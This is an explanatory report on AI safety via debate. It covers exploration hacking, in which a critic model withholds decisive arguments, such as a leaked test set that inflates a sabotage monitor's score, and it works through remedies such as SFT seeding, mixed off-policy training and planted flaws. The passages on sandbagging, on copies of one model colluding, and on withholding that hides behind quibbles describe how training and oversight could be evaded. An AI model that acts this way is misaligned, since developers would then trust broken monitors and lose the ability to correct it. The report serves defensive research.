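# Training AI debaters on demonstrated arguments so that they cannot withhold strong ones

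## What does it mean for an AI debater to withhold a strong argument?

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict sets each system's reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. It depends on debaters making the strongest arguments available to them. A debater that withholds one can leave the judge with a wrong verdict, and because of how the training works, it may go on doing so indefinitely.

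### The debate game

In the original version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

Later experiments often give the debaters different roles. A proposer states and defends an answer, and a critic looks for flaws in it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used this arrangement at Google DeepMind to train a model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. The proposer's reward $r$ was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received $1-r$. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

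Irving and colleagues argue that a weak judge can still be useful because the debaters narrow the dispute to a point the judge can settle. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare every destination in every respect. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a professional's move was good, but can count the score once two professionals have played the game out. The argument depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this is true in a given setting as an empirical question.

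There is some evidence for it. In their toy experiment, an image classifier that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. Kenton and colleagues report a smaller gain in a far more realistic setting. Their model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer with the critic.

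The judge in a debate relies heavily on what the debaters leave unchallenged. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal a single pixel. If Alice states the colour of some pixel and Bob declines to reveal it, the judge can take that as an admission that Alice is right. This inference holds only if Bob would have objected whenever he had grounds to.

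### A critic that stays quiet about a data leak

Suppose an AI research agent reports on a new monitor, a model that scans code written by other AI systems for signs of sabotage. The agent claims that the monitor catches 96% of the sabotage in a test set. The figure is worthless because much of the test set had leaked into the monitor's training data, so the monitor had in effect seen the answers. In a debate about the result, the agent is the proposer and defends it. The critic has access to the data files and is able to point out the overlap, which the judge could confirm by comparing a few entries. Instead, the critic writes that the main chart lacks error bars and that the summary is too confident. The judge agrees about the chart and accepts the result.

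Nothing in that critique is false. A misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, could still have a reason to prefer it, because developers who trust a broken monitor will catch less of what the model does later. The critic "knows" about the leak in the sense that the same model would point it out in other circumstances, for instance if a user asked it to compare the two files.

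Whether training stops this depends on the arguments available during training. One would expect it to, since a critic that exposed the leak would win the debate.

### Training can reinforce only what the model tries

Reinforcement learning (RL) works on outputs that the model produces. In *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Shlegeris and Stastny describe how the trainer samples many outputs for a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest variant, expert iteration, the trainer trains the model further on its own best output.

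Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not require sampling from the model. The trainer supplies example texts and raises the probability that the model will produce them, whoever wrote them. Researchers call text sampled from the model being trained on-policy data, and text from any other source, such as a person or a different model, off-policy data. RL on language models mainly uses on-policy data because the model is often the cheapest source of good examples, and it is the only source when developers want it to outperform people and every model they trust.

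In a round of RL, the trainer samples eight critiques of the monitor result. One complains about error bars, another about the wording of the summary, another about a missing citation. The complaint about error bars sways two of the judge's eight votes and the rest sway none, so training makes complaints about error bars more likely. After many such rounds, the critic writes excellent complaints about presentation. Pointing out the leak would have won the debate outright, but no sample mentioned it, so training doesn't make the critic more likely to raise it. If all eight critiques fare equally badly, the rewards don't change the critic at all under GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm that scores each output against the others sampled for the same prompt.

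The players in the digit experiment could not have withheld strong moves this way. A search procedure chose each move after running 10,000 trial continuations, so it could find a strong move even if the player was not inclined to make it. A language model in RL tries only the arguments it samples, so it may never try a strong argument that it is inclined to avoid.

### Exploration hacking, defined

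Researchers call the strategic version of this behaviour exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines it informally as an agent "strategically altering its exploration during RL training to influence the training outcome", and also gives a formal definition with two conditions.

Let $\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces output $\tau$ in response to prompt $x$. Let $\mathcal{T}^*(x)$ be the set of target outputs, which a model would produce with at least some fixed probability if its training went as the developer hopes. In the example, $x$ consists of the monitor result and the request for a critique, and $\mathcal{T}^*(x)$ contains the critiques that expose the leak.

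The condition of systematic under-sampling requires that, on a non-negligible part of the training prompts, the model almost never produces a target output:

$$\Pr_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[\tau \in \mathcal{T}^*(x) \mid x] \approx 0.$$

The latent ability condition requires that the gap not come from a lack of capacity. As evidence, Jang and colleagues accept either a prompt $x'$, similar in meaning to $x$, on which the model produces target outputs with substantial probability, or a model with nearly the same weights, $\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert < \delta$, that produces them on $x$ itself.

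Jang and colleagues offer these tests as heuristics and invite improvements, and both tests leave some cases unclear. A critic that confirms the leak when asked "do these files overlap?" has received a hint, and answering that question is easier than thinking to ask it. In the test that uses nearby weights, a little extra training might uncover an ability the model already had or teach it a new one, and the definition doesn't specify how small $\delta$ must be to rule out teaching.

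The formal conditions also leave out the word "strategically", so a model could satisfy both through an accident of earlier training. Brown, Kirch and colleagues emphasise this possibility in a conceptual post from September 2026, arguing that unwanted behaviour can survive RL through ordinary flaws in the set-up. The motive makes no immediate difference to the developer who never hears about the leak. It matters more when choosing a remedy, because a model with a reason to withhold may work around a fix that would stop accidental withholding.

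Some arguments are easier to withhold than others. Shlegeris and Stastny give the example of a model that has learnt of an undisclosed flaw in Linux and never uses it while its developers train it to break into Linux machines. The model can do this because it already knows about the flaw, and because exploiting it is so unlike anything else the model might try that random sampling will not produce it by accident. The data leak has both properties. A critic looking for problems with error bars is unlikely to write, by chance, a sentence naming the test entries that also appear in the training file.

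Training can appear to succeed even when the model withholds strong arguments. Jang and colleagues distinguish complete under-exploration, where the model avoids high reward and the reward curve stays flat, from partial under-exploration, where reward grows but the model still avoids the target outputs. A critic that gets steadily better at attacking charts while withholding a strong argument is an example of the partial kind.

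### Other reasons a strong argument may go unmade

A missing argument is weak evidence of withholding. Good strategies can be hard to find, and a critic that has never learnt to compare training and test files will miss the leak without withholding anything. The rules of the debate may also prevent a critic from making an argument well. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words because, without a cap, the critic won almost every debate through length alone. They concede that the cap can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

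Experimenters therefore try to establish first what a debater is able to do. In experiments reported in a companion post, Brown and colleagues kept only the questions that their critic answered correctly when asked directly. If the critic later accepted a false answer to one of these questions, they could be fairly sure that it could have given the correct one, though they checked each question only once.

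Shlegeris and Stastny describe a case between inability and withholding, in which a model does not live up to its potential. A critic might have ten plausible ways to audit a dataset, not know which works best, and always use the same one. If another works better, training will not reveal it. The critic is not holding back an argument that it could make today, so the latent-ability condition may well not be met, but the developer ends up with the same poor critic as if it were withholding.

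Withholding a strong argument is different from reward hacking, in which a model gets reward it has not earned by exploiting errors in the way its trainers score it. A critic that withholds an argument usually gives up reward it could have had. Kenton and colleagues saw reward hacking when they trained their model with no critic, and it learnt to insert comments in which it posed as the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs by the time training was 30% complete, and reward went up while accuracy went down.

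A critic can withhold a strong argument and exploit a weakness in the judge at the same time, which makes the withholding harder to detect. If emphatic complaints about charts easily sway the judge, a critic can win without mentioning the leak, so its reward won't reveal that it withheld anything. The transcript may not help much either. Kenton and colleagues' critic learnt to quibble over ambiguities in the wording of problems, which rarely won it a majority of the votes, and this could be explained without supposing a hidden motive. A critic that was withholding a decisive objection could produce a transcript full of similar quibbles.

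Debate researchers also worry about obfuscated arguments, which are easy to confuse with withholding because in both cases the judge never hears what is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest human debaters could often build long arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Its simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number known to be a product of smaller primes that nobody has found. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that the number has prime factors, so at least one of the claims is false, but working out which would be a large step towards finding those factors. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither can point to the faulty step.

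The leak differs from an obfuscated argument because the critic can name the files and the judge can check them. The remedies differ too. Researchers have tried to counter obfuscation by redesigning the rules of debate so that obfuscated arguments no longer help a debater win, whereas fixing withholding requires some way to get the model to make the argument. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart, because "Something is probably wrong here, but I can't say where" is the honest reply to an obfuscated argument and also a convenient reply for a critic that is withholding one.

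### Why a copy of the same model may not expose it

Self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, usually repairs weaknesses because the opponent exploits them. If a chess program neglects one side of the board, a copy will sooner or later attack there, and training will reinforce the defences that work. Self-play may not do the same for debaters.

But in current experiments the debaters tend to be closely related models. Kenton and colleagues used a single set of weights for both roles, with a different prompt for each, and so did Brown and colleagues. If that model has a reason to hide the leak, it has that reason in both roles. It leaves the leak out of its report as proposer and out of its reply as critic. The copies don't need to communicate or agree on this, since the same weights can make the same choice twice. *A Conceptual Framework for Exploration Hacking*, a post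 that preceded the paper by Jang and colleagues, raises the possibility that a coalition of misaligned models could collude to undermine the debate by under-exploring valid counter-arguments.

A critic that withholds a strong argument is punished in a sense, because the proposer wins a debate it should have lost and the critic's reward drops. The low reward shows that all the sampled critiques were poor, but not what a better one would have been. The two rewards still sum to one, so the average across both roles looks normal. Kenton and colleagues warn that a steady win rate in self-play reveals little, because both sides may be improving at the same pace, so they played each version of the model against slightly earlier and later ones. This is a sensible test of whether learning has stopped, but it cannot detect an argument that every version leaves out.

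Their experiments also give some reason for hope. They prompted the proposer to give wrong answers and, in some runs, prompted the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. Training largely overrode these instructions, and accuracy rose to about the level of the ordinary runs. With a deliberately weakened judge, however, the misaligned critic kept inventing errors until the end of training. Kenton and colleagues call prompting a relatively mild stress test. It is mild because a model instructed to misbehave sometimes slips into good behaviour, at one point writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training can reinforce those slips, but it has no good behaviour to reinforce if a critic withholds the leak every time.

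Nobody has shown that a deployed model withholds arguments in this way. But Jang and colleagues found that when current frontier models have enough information about their training, they sometimes reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration, so the possibility is worth planning for.

### What depends on it

The safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) depends on debaters not withholding strong arguments. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one, written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The monitor with the leaked test set would be one such result. The paper's core claim is that debate training can put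 an upper limit on the share of the agent's outputs that are misaligned, provided the model does not deliberately underperform during training. Buhl and colleagues describe this failure as debaters not using good counterarguments that they do not want people to know about. To rule it out, they require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the trained model is not forgoing substantial reward by leaving good strategies untried. They say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

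As a partial remedy, Ryan Greenblatt proposed in Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* (2025) training the model to imitate high-quality human examples before RL begins, so that RL starts from behaviour at least that good. He recommended aggressively training debaters and critics to point out flaws that people have inserted into the work or already know are there, a step called seeding in this report.

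## How can imitation bring a withheld argument back into training?

Greenblatt's proposal in the Redwood Research notes uses imitation because imitation, unlike RL, can train a model on an argument the model hasn't already produced.

### The push on an argument that the critic almost never makes

Suppose the critic sees a single prompt, the monitor result with the leaked test set, and exactly one argument wins the debate. That argument, which exposes the leak, earns a reward of 1, and every other argument earns 0. The critic gives each possible argument a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Let $z$ be the logit of the winning argument and $p$ its probability.

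RL tries to raise the expected reward, which in this case is just $p$. The expected policy gradient on the logit is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1-p).$$

SFT on a demonstration of the argument raises its log-probability instead, so the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{p}\,p(1-p) = 1-p.$$

If the critic already exposes the leak half the time, the RL gradient is 0.25 and the imitation gradient is 0.5, which are similar in size. If it exposes the leak once in a million attempts, the RL gradient is about 0.000001 and the imitation gradient is 0.999999. RL then barely changes how often the critic makes the suppressed argument, while imitation pushes hardest when $p$ is smallest. The RL gradient has an extra factor of $p$ because the critic has to sample the argument before RL can reinforce it. When the critic does sample it, RL reinforces it about as strongly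 as a demonstration would.

If each training step moves $z$ by exactly the gradient, raising $p$ from one in a million to one half takes about 15 steps of imitation but about a million steps of RL.

A real language model assigns logits to tokens (words or pieces of words), not to whole arguments, and all of them depend on the same weights. But Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar result for real models. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own outputs for a prompt, then the size of the expected RL gradient for that prompt is at most

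$$6\,L\,J\,\sigma^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the output length and $J$ measures how strongly the token logits respond to the weights. In the example $\sigma$ is about 0.001. The bound is looser than the exact figure above, but it applies to any reward, and it doesn't matter how far the model is from the best achievable score. The SFT gradient need not vanish in the same circumstances. Razin and colleagues expect the problem to arise when developers try to reverse a behaviour that the model already has, and withholding fits that description.

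They also tested whether better exploration would be enough, and found that RL could still be extremely slow in controlled experiments that ruled out insufficient exploration as the cause. Raising the learning rate, sampling at a higher temperature and rewarding varied outputs were not enough. A short SFT phase worked best of the remedies they tried. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the inputs let RL reach 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all the inputs. These were small models from GPT-2's generation with no incentive to withhold anything, so the 1% figure may be optimistic for a critic that has such an incentive.

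### How often RL would come across the argument

Expected gradients are averages, but a training run works with samples. Suppose the developer trains on 10,000 prompts and samples 16 critiques for each, and the winning argument has a one-in-a-million probability on every prompt. Of the 160,000 critiques, an expected 0.16 will make the winning argument, and there is about an 85% chance that none will.

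Now suppose SFT first raises the probability to 0.05. The chance that a group of 16 critiques contains at least one hit is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{16} \approx 0.56,$$

and the whole run yields about 8,000 hits. The critic still fails to expose the leak in 95% of its attempts, so the demonstrations have not made it a good critic. They have given RL something to work with.

The group matters because of how GRPO scores outputs. For each critique $i$ with reward $r_i$, it computes an advantage

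$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes critiques with positive advantages more likely and critiques with negative advantages less likely. If all 16 critiques earn 0, every numerator is zero and GRPO learns nothing from the group. The same happens if they all earn 1. With one hit in 16, the mean is 0.0625, the hit has an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others has about −0.26, so one success is enough for a strong update.

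Some versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from a reference copy. Jang and colleagues point out that when all the rewards in a group are equal, this penalty is the only term left in the objective. If the reference copy is the original withholding model, the penalty pulls the critic back towards withholding. A developer who seeds a critic would therefore do better to take the reference copy after SFT.

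Larger groups help only once the argument has a reasonable probability. A group of 64 contains the argument at least once 96% of the time if its probability is 0.05, but only about 0.006% of the time if its probability is one in a million.

*ReToolSQL* (2026) describes the same problem in a system that translates questions into database queries. On hard questions the model almost never produced a correct query, so every query in a group was wrong and the group gave no gradient. *ReToolSQL* addressed this before RL began by showing the model the correct query, having it write reasoning that led there, filtering out examples that revealed the hint, and training it on the rest.

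Groups in which every sample gets the same score are probably rarer in debate than in tasks with a single right answer, because a judge who casts several votes will usually prefer some critiques to others. This doesn't help with the leak, because the critic only learns from the differences in score which of its complaints about presentation works best.

### Three effects of a demonstration

The calculation so far covers only the demonstrated argument. Developers would like seeding to do more, and it might have three distinct effects.

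The most certain effect of imitation is to make the demonstrated argument likely. Brown, Kirch and colleagues write that SFT before RL puts reasonable probability on good behaviour "at least for the specific inputs trained on". In the softmax model above, no other argument gains probability. If a second withheld argument on the same prompt has probability $q$, the imitation gradient on its logit is $-q$, so SFT on the first argument makes the second very slightly less likely. If the demonstrated argument rises to a probability of 0.05, every other argument on the prompt loses about 5% of its probability.

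Demonstrations also affect how skilled a critic is when RL begins. A critic that has imitated several hundred competent critiques starts out roughly competent, and it has to find critiques at least as good to improve its reward. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found a similar effect in models learning the number game Countdown. Models that lacked habits such as checking their work and backtracking from dead ends improved substantially under RL after a small amount of fine-tuning on those habits. A critic that learns from demonstrations to compare data files might similarly get better at comparing them during RL. But this only helps with improvements that ordinary sampling is likely to find. A critic can match the human critiques it has imitated and still withhold a stronger argument that none of them contained.

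Imitation can make arguments nobody demonstrated more likely by weakening the critic's general disposition to withhold. Suppose the logit of each withheld argument is $s_i - d$, where $s_i$ is specific to that argument and $d$ is a penalty the critic applies to every argument it would rather not make. Training on a demonstration of one such argument raises its $s_i$ and lowers $d$ by equal amounts. Raising that argument's probability from one in a million to 0.05 takes an increase of about 10.9 in the logit, so each change contributes about 5.4. A withheld argument on a different prompt, with no demonstration, has the same $d$ in its logit, so it becomes about 230 times as likely. If it also started at one in a million, the expected number of times it appears in 160,000 samples rises from 0.16 to about 37, which gives RL something to reinforce.

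In this model, it helps to demonstrate a variety of withheld arguments. If the trainer demonstrates nine different ones, all nine lower the shared penalty $d$, while only one affects each $s_i$. The shared penalty then accounts for nine tenths of the change, and the probability of an undemonstrated argument rises to about 0.017.

This arithmetic assumes that a single disposition lies behind all the withheld arguments, which is in doubt. The critic might instead learn only a narrow exception, such as "mention overlapping data files", and keep withholding other arguments. Brown and colleagues expect an agent with one overall aim and one strategy to stop withholding on every task once training corrects it on any of them, whereas an agent that withholds on different tasks for different reasons may continue most of its withholding. They also observed what they call generalisation splitting, in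 which improvement on one set of questions stopped carrying over to another when the model was trying to underperform on one of the sets.

Redwood Research treats this as the key question about exploration hacking, and Greenblatt thinks the withholding model may have the harder task. To keep withholding an argument after an update, the model has to become willing to make some arguments while still never making others, and each slip gives training another example. In the conjectured exploration cascade, each newly reinforced argument further weakens the model's disposition to withhold and brings out more arguments. Whether the cascade would reach arguments that no person could have written is a separate, harder question.

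Some evidence from ordinary reasoning tasks suggests that what SFT teaches depends on the breadth of the demonstrations. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalise better than RL when the training examples come from a carefully mixed set of sources and the number of samples matches RL's. The paper links the improvement to better coverage of rarely used methods. This is encouraging for seeding with varied critiques, but the result may not extend to methods that a model has a reason to avoid.

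### A warm start, or demonstrations throughout?

A developer can train on demonstrations once, before RL (a "warm start"), or keep adding them during RL. The second approach has a long history in robotics and games. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) describes how older methods often kept expert examples in the store of past experience that the agent learnt from, and added an imitation term to the RL objective.

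*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models with a method called LUFFY. For each mathematics problem, the model writes seven solutions and the trainer adds one by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, to complete the GRPO group. If all seven of the model's own solutions fail, the group mean is 0.125. LUFFY does not divide by the standard deviation, so the expert solution has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. The model can therefore learn from the group, which it could not do if every solution were wrong. If all seven succeed, the rewards are equal and the expert solution has no effect. The model thus imitates the expert more on problems where more of its own solutions fail.

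When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on a set of problems too hard for it, its reward collapsed to zero with ordinary RL but rose steadily with LUFFY. LUFFY's formula has a problem, although this result makes the method look well suited to training a critic that withholds arguments.

When GRPO trains on text from another source, it weights each token by an importance ratio, the model's probability of the token divided by the source's. Yan and colleagues set the source's probability to 1, since the true value is usually hard to obtain, so the ratio becomes $p$, now the model's probability of the token. The gradient on the token's logit is then at most $p(1-p)$ times the advantage. This is the same factor that made RL so weak, and it applies even though the demonstration is in the batch. They noticed that training reinforced the expert tokens the model already found likely and neglected the unfamiliar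 ones. Their remedy, policy shaping, replaces the ratio $p$ with $p/(p+0.1)$, which strengthens the gradient on rare tokens.

It strengthens the update by a factor of ten at most. In *MOER*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) set the same limit by dividing by the model's own probability, as SFT in effect does, but never by less than 0.1. They set it because very large updates on improbable tokens can make training unstable, and they suggest that all these objectives are essentially softened versions of SFT. The table gives the gradient on a demonstrated token's logit under each rule, before multiplying by the advantage.

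| Probability of the token | Mixed GRPO without shaping | LUFFY | MOER | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The softening is greatest in the top rows. Most tokens in the sentence that exposes the leak are predictable once the sentence has begun, and the suppression probably falls on the few that begin the accusation. Mixed training is weakest relative to SFT on those tokens.

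Another approach is to make demonstrations look more like the model's own writing. *Reason in the Words You Speak* (2026) studied models that answer questions about video and found that clipping, a common safeguard in GRPO, suppressed updates on the most important tokens of expert reasoning. Its solution was to paraphrase the expert's text into the model's own style. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), the model being trained writes the extra examples itself, guided by a rationale. Neither method was designed for a model that is trying to withhold an argument. A critic that rewrites a demonstration in its own words could leave out the damaging sentence, so the trainer would have to check that the rewrite still contains the argument.

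The published results at first favoured mixing. Yan and colleagues reported an average of 50.1 across six mathematics benchmarks for LUFFY, against 48.2 for SFT followed by RL, both starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) then found, in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, that two software bugs had weakened the SFT side of this and several similar comparisons. The worse bug was in a widely used training library. When the software split a batch into smaller pieces to save memory, it passed only the first piece's gradients to the optimiser. With both bugs fixed, SFT alone scored 52.2 and SFT followed by RL scored 57.0, while the best published score among the five mixed methods they compared was 53.2.

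The gap was much wider on Llama-3.1-8B, which saw little mathematics in its original training. SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7, compared with 21.5 for the best mixed method. After SFT, the model began RL earning about 60% of the available reward, while LUFFY and a similar method never got above 30% in 500 steps. Limozin and colleagues attribute this to the mixed methods having to teach the model the skill and refine it at the same time, while most of its own samples still earn nothing. A withholding critic starts RL in much the same position, so these results favour a full SFT warm start.

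*MOER*, published later, reports 49.1 on six mathematics benchmarks with the same base model and training data. This is well below 57.0, although differences between the two groups' evaluations may explain some of the gap.

Limozin and colleagues say that mixed training on top of a sound warm start might help further, and that none of the papers they examined had reported trying it. Mixing may also avoid some of the damage that a long SFT phase can do to other abilities. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested running SFT and RL in parallel, with one batch going through an RL optimiser and a separate batch of demonstrations through an SFT optimiser at every step. This kept the model's general abilities about level with RL alone, whereas the recipes based on SFT lost 5 to 8 percentage points. The model became more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts but less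 likely to solve it on the first. That would be a poor trade for a finished debater, but it is a better one during training because RL needs only one good critique in the group.

*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) compared giving a model guidance on every problem, only on problems where fewer than a quarter of its attempts succeeded, and only on problems where all of them failed. The last worked best, and too much guidance held the model back. A debate trainer couldn't copy this rule directly, because a critic that wins two votes with a point about error bars has not failed outright. The trainer would need to check whether any of the sampled critiques mentioned the known flaw, and show the demonstration if none did.

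*MOER* includes partial demonstrations, which might suit critics. The model sees the opening of the expert's reasoning and has to finish it, and the openings get shorter as training goes on. If the model's answer is wrong, the trainer substitutes the full expert text. A critic given "The test set shares entries with" could still change the subject, but the trainer could then substitute the complete critique.

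### Why a seeded argument needs a reward to last

Brown and colleagues describe five stages by which RL removes a behaviour. Training must include prompts that bring the behaviour out, the model must sometimes depart from it, the departures must change the reward, the reward must change the model, and the change must carry over to other prompts. Seeding supplies the departures, and whether they change the reward depends on the judge.

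Suppose the judge's average reward for the seeded argument is $r$, and for the critic's other arguments it is $b$. The expected RL gradient on the seeded argument's logit becomes

$$p(1-p)(r-b).$$

With $r=1$ and $b=0$ this is the formula from the start. If the judge gives the leak two votes out of eight, perhaps because the proposer has a smooth reply, and gives complaints about charts four out of eight, then $r-b$ is −0.25 and RL makes the seeded argument less likely. After a warm start alone, nothing stops its probability from falling again, and the lower it gets, the less often RL would sample the argument and be able to reinforce it if the judge later came to favor it. Gandhi and colleagues similarly expect RL to strengthen or suppress the habits they taught their models, depending on the task.

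Adding the demonstration to the GRPO group can make this worse. In mathematics, the expert solution almost always earns full reward because it is correct, as *BREAD* (2025) notes in its algorithm. In a debate, the judge would score the demonstrated critique like any other. If it scores below the group mean, its advantage is negative and the critic is trained to avoid it. With an inserted flaw, the trainer knows that the critique is correct and could give it full reward regardless of the judge's verdict.

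A separate imitation term avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the judge. If the trainer adds it with weight $\lambda$, the total gradient on the logit is

$$\lambda(1-p) + p(1-p)(r-b).$$

When $r$ is below $b$ and $\lambda$ is smaller than the difference, the two terms balance at $p = \lambda/(b-r)$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and the votes above, the argument's probability settles at 0.04 instead of falling to zero. The critic therefore loses some debates that it could have won by talking about charts, and the probability stays up only where the trainer keeps supplying demonstrations. But at 0.04 a group of 16 still includes the argument almost half the time, so RL could start reinforcing it if the developer found a judge that recognised the leak as decisive.

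## Who can supply the demonstrations, and what should they show?

Imitation can train a critic on arguments that it never makes, but those arguments have to come from another source. The trainer can ask people to write critiques, plant flaws or correct the critic's drafts, and can also take arguments from other models. These sources differ a good deal in cost and in which withheld arguments they can supply.

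### Flaws in the work and flaws in the opponent's argument

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt points out that debaters who argue about an AI agent's action need practice on two kinds of flaw: those in the original action and those in the other debater's argument. The data leak calls for both. Suppose the test set holds 500 samples of sabotaged code, and 460 of them also appear in the training data. The monitor catches all 460, plus 20 of the 40 it has never seen, which makes 480 out of 500, or 96%. A demonstration about the original work could read:

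> The 96% figure does not show that the monitor works. Of the 500 test samples, 460 appear word for word in the training file. Test sample 17, for example, is training sample 2,051. The monitor caught only 20 of the 40 samples that were not in the training file.

The proposer might reply that a script removed duplicates before training, so any remaining overlap must be trivial. A demonstration about that argument could read:

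> The script compares file names. The leaked samples have different names in the two files, so the script removed none of them. Test sample 17 and training sample 2,051 have different names and identical code.

The agent's original report never mentioned the script, so a critic trained only on flaws in finished work would not have practised answering this defence. A critic that withholds strong arguments could raise the leak and then concede to the bad reply, which might leave the judge more confident in the result than before. Proposers need such examples too, because critics sometimes make false objections.

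Flaws in arguments take more work to collect, since the trainer needs an argument to attack. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) already provides five datasets of expert-annotated errors, intended mainly for evaluating oversight methods. For each of 648 programming problems, GPT-4 wrote one argument that a proposed solution was correct and one that it was wrong, and programmers marked the mistakes in both. For another dataset, specialists in law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban reviewed 452 model-written arguments sentence by sentence.

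### Critiques written by experts

The most direct method is to have an expert read a piece of work and write down what is wrong with it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to imitate about 15,000 critiques of summaries, along with examples of related tasks. They asked the contractors who wrote the critiques to be specific and not to combine unrelated issues in one critique, which are good habits for a debater too. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone.

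The models were still better at telling good summaries from bad ones than at stating what was wrong with the bad ones, and this gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. The models had no incentive to withhold criticism, yet even after imitating thousands of human critiques, they apparently left out some flaws they could detect.

Expert time is expensive, and reviewing even a short piece of work can take a lot of it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that contractors with a median of five years' Python experience took around 50 minutes to critique a short piece of code. The clinicians who worked for Recchia and colleagues spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question. A research result with data files and training scripts would presumably take longer.

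Training needn't take an enormous number of examples. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports that SFT on 4,500 carefully curated critiques raised a small model's F1 score from 34.1 to 54.1, and RL then raised it to 63.5. F1 falls when a critic misses errors or raises false alarms. At 50 minutes each, though, writing 4,500 critiques by hand would take 3,750 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

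Experts can also write down only what they find, so an expert who never opens the training file won't demonstrate the critique that exposes the leak. In the OpenAI study, both an ordinary chat model and a specially trained critic caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to short reviews, gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular software libraries, and the difficulty of some of the bugs. Recchia and colleagues chose the 319 medical questions to be hard, and on 97 of them neither clinician gave the answer in the official key.

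### Flaws that the trainer has planted

A person who plants a flaw knows the right critique, even if no reviewer would have found it. Inserted flaws are therefore attractive for seeding, because a trainer can demonstrate arguments that experts would not discover, as long as somebody can think of the flaw.

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review. The contractors then ranked these reference critiques against the model's own, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model for RL. The same descriptions could also serve as demonstrations for SFT. Inserting bugs made it easier for raters to agree on which critique was better, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

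The contractors had to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This filter is lenient, since a bug that the critic catches 80% of the time still passes with probability $1-0.8^3 \approx 0.49$, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The same check could also help identify flaws that a critic is withholding. A withholding critic might miss a glaring flaw in all three attempts, and the trainer would want a demonstration for that flaw.

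The trainer would plant the data leak by copying 460 test samples into the training file of an otherwise sound monitor project, retraining the monitor and having the agent report the new score. Changing the files without retraining would take less compute, but the reported score would no longer match the files, and the critic could learn to look for that mismatch instead of for leaks.

Models can help write the demonstrations. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 draft deceptive solutions to graduate-level science questions, and experts then revised 165 of the 198 drafts, often to make the errors harder to spot. Without expert revision, models may produce flaws that are too easy to spot. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples of injected bugs, such as a basic misunderstanding of absolute values, and contrasts them with the subtler errors that arise in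 real mathematical reasoning.

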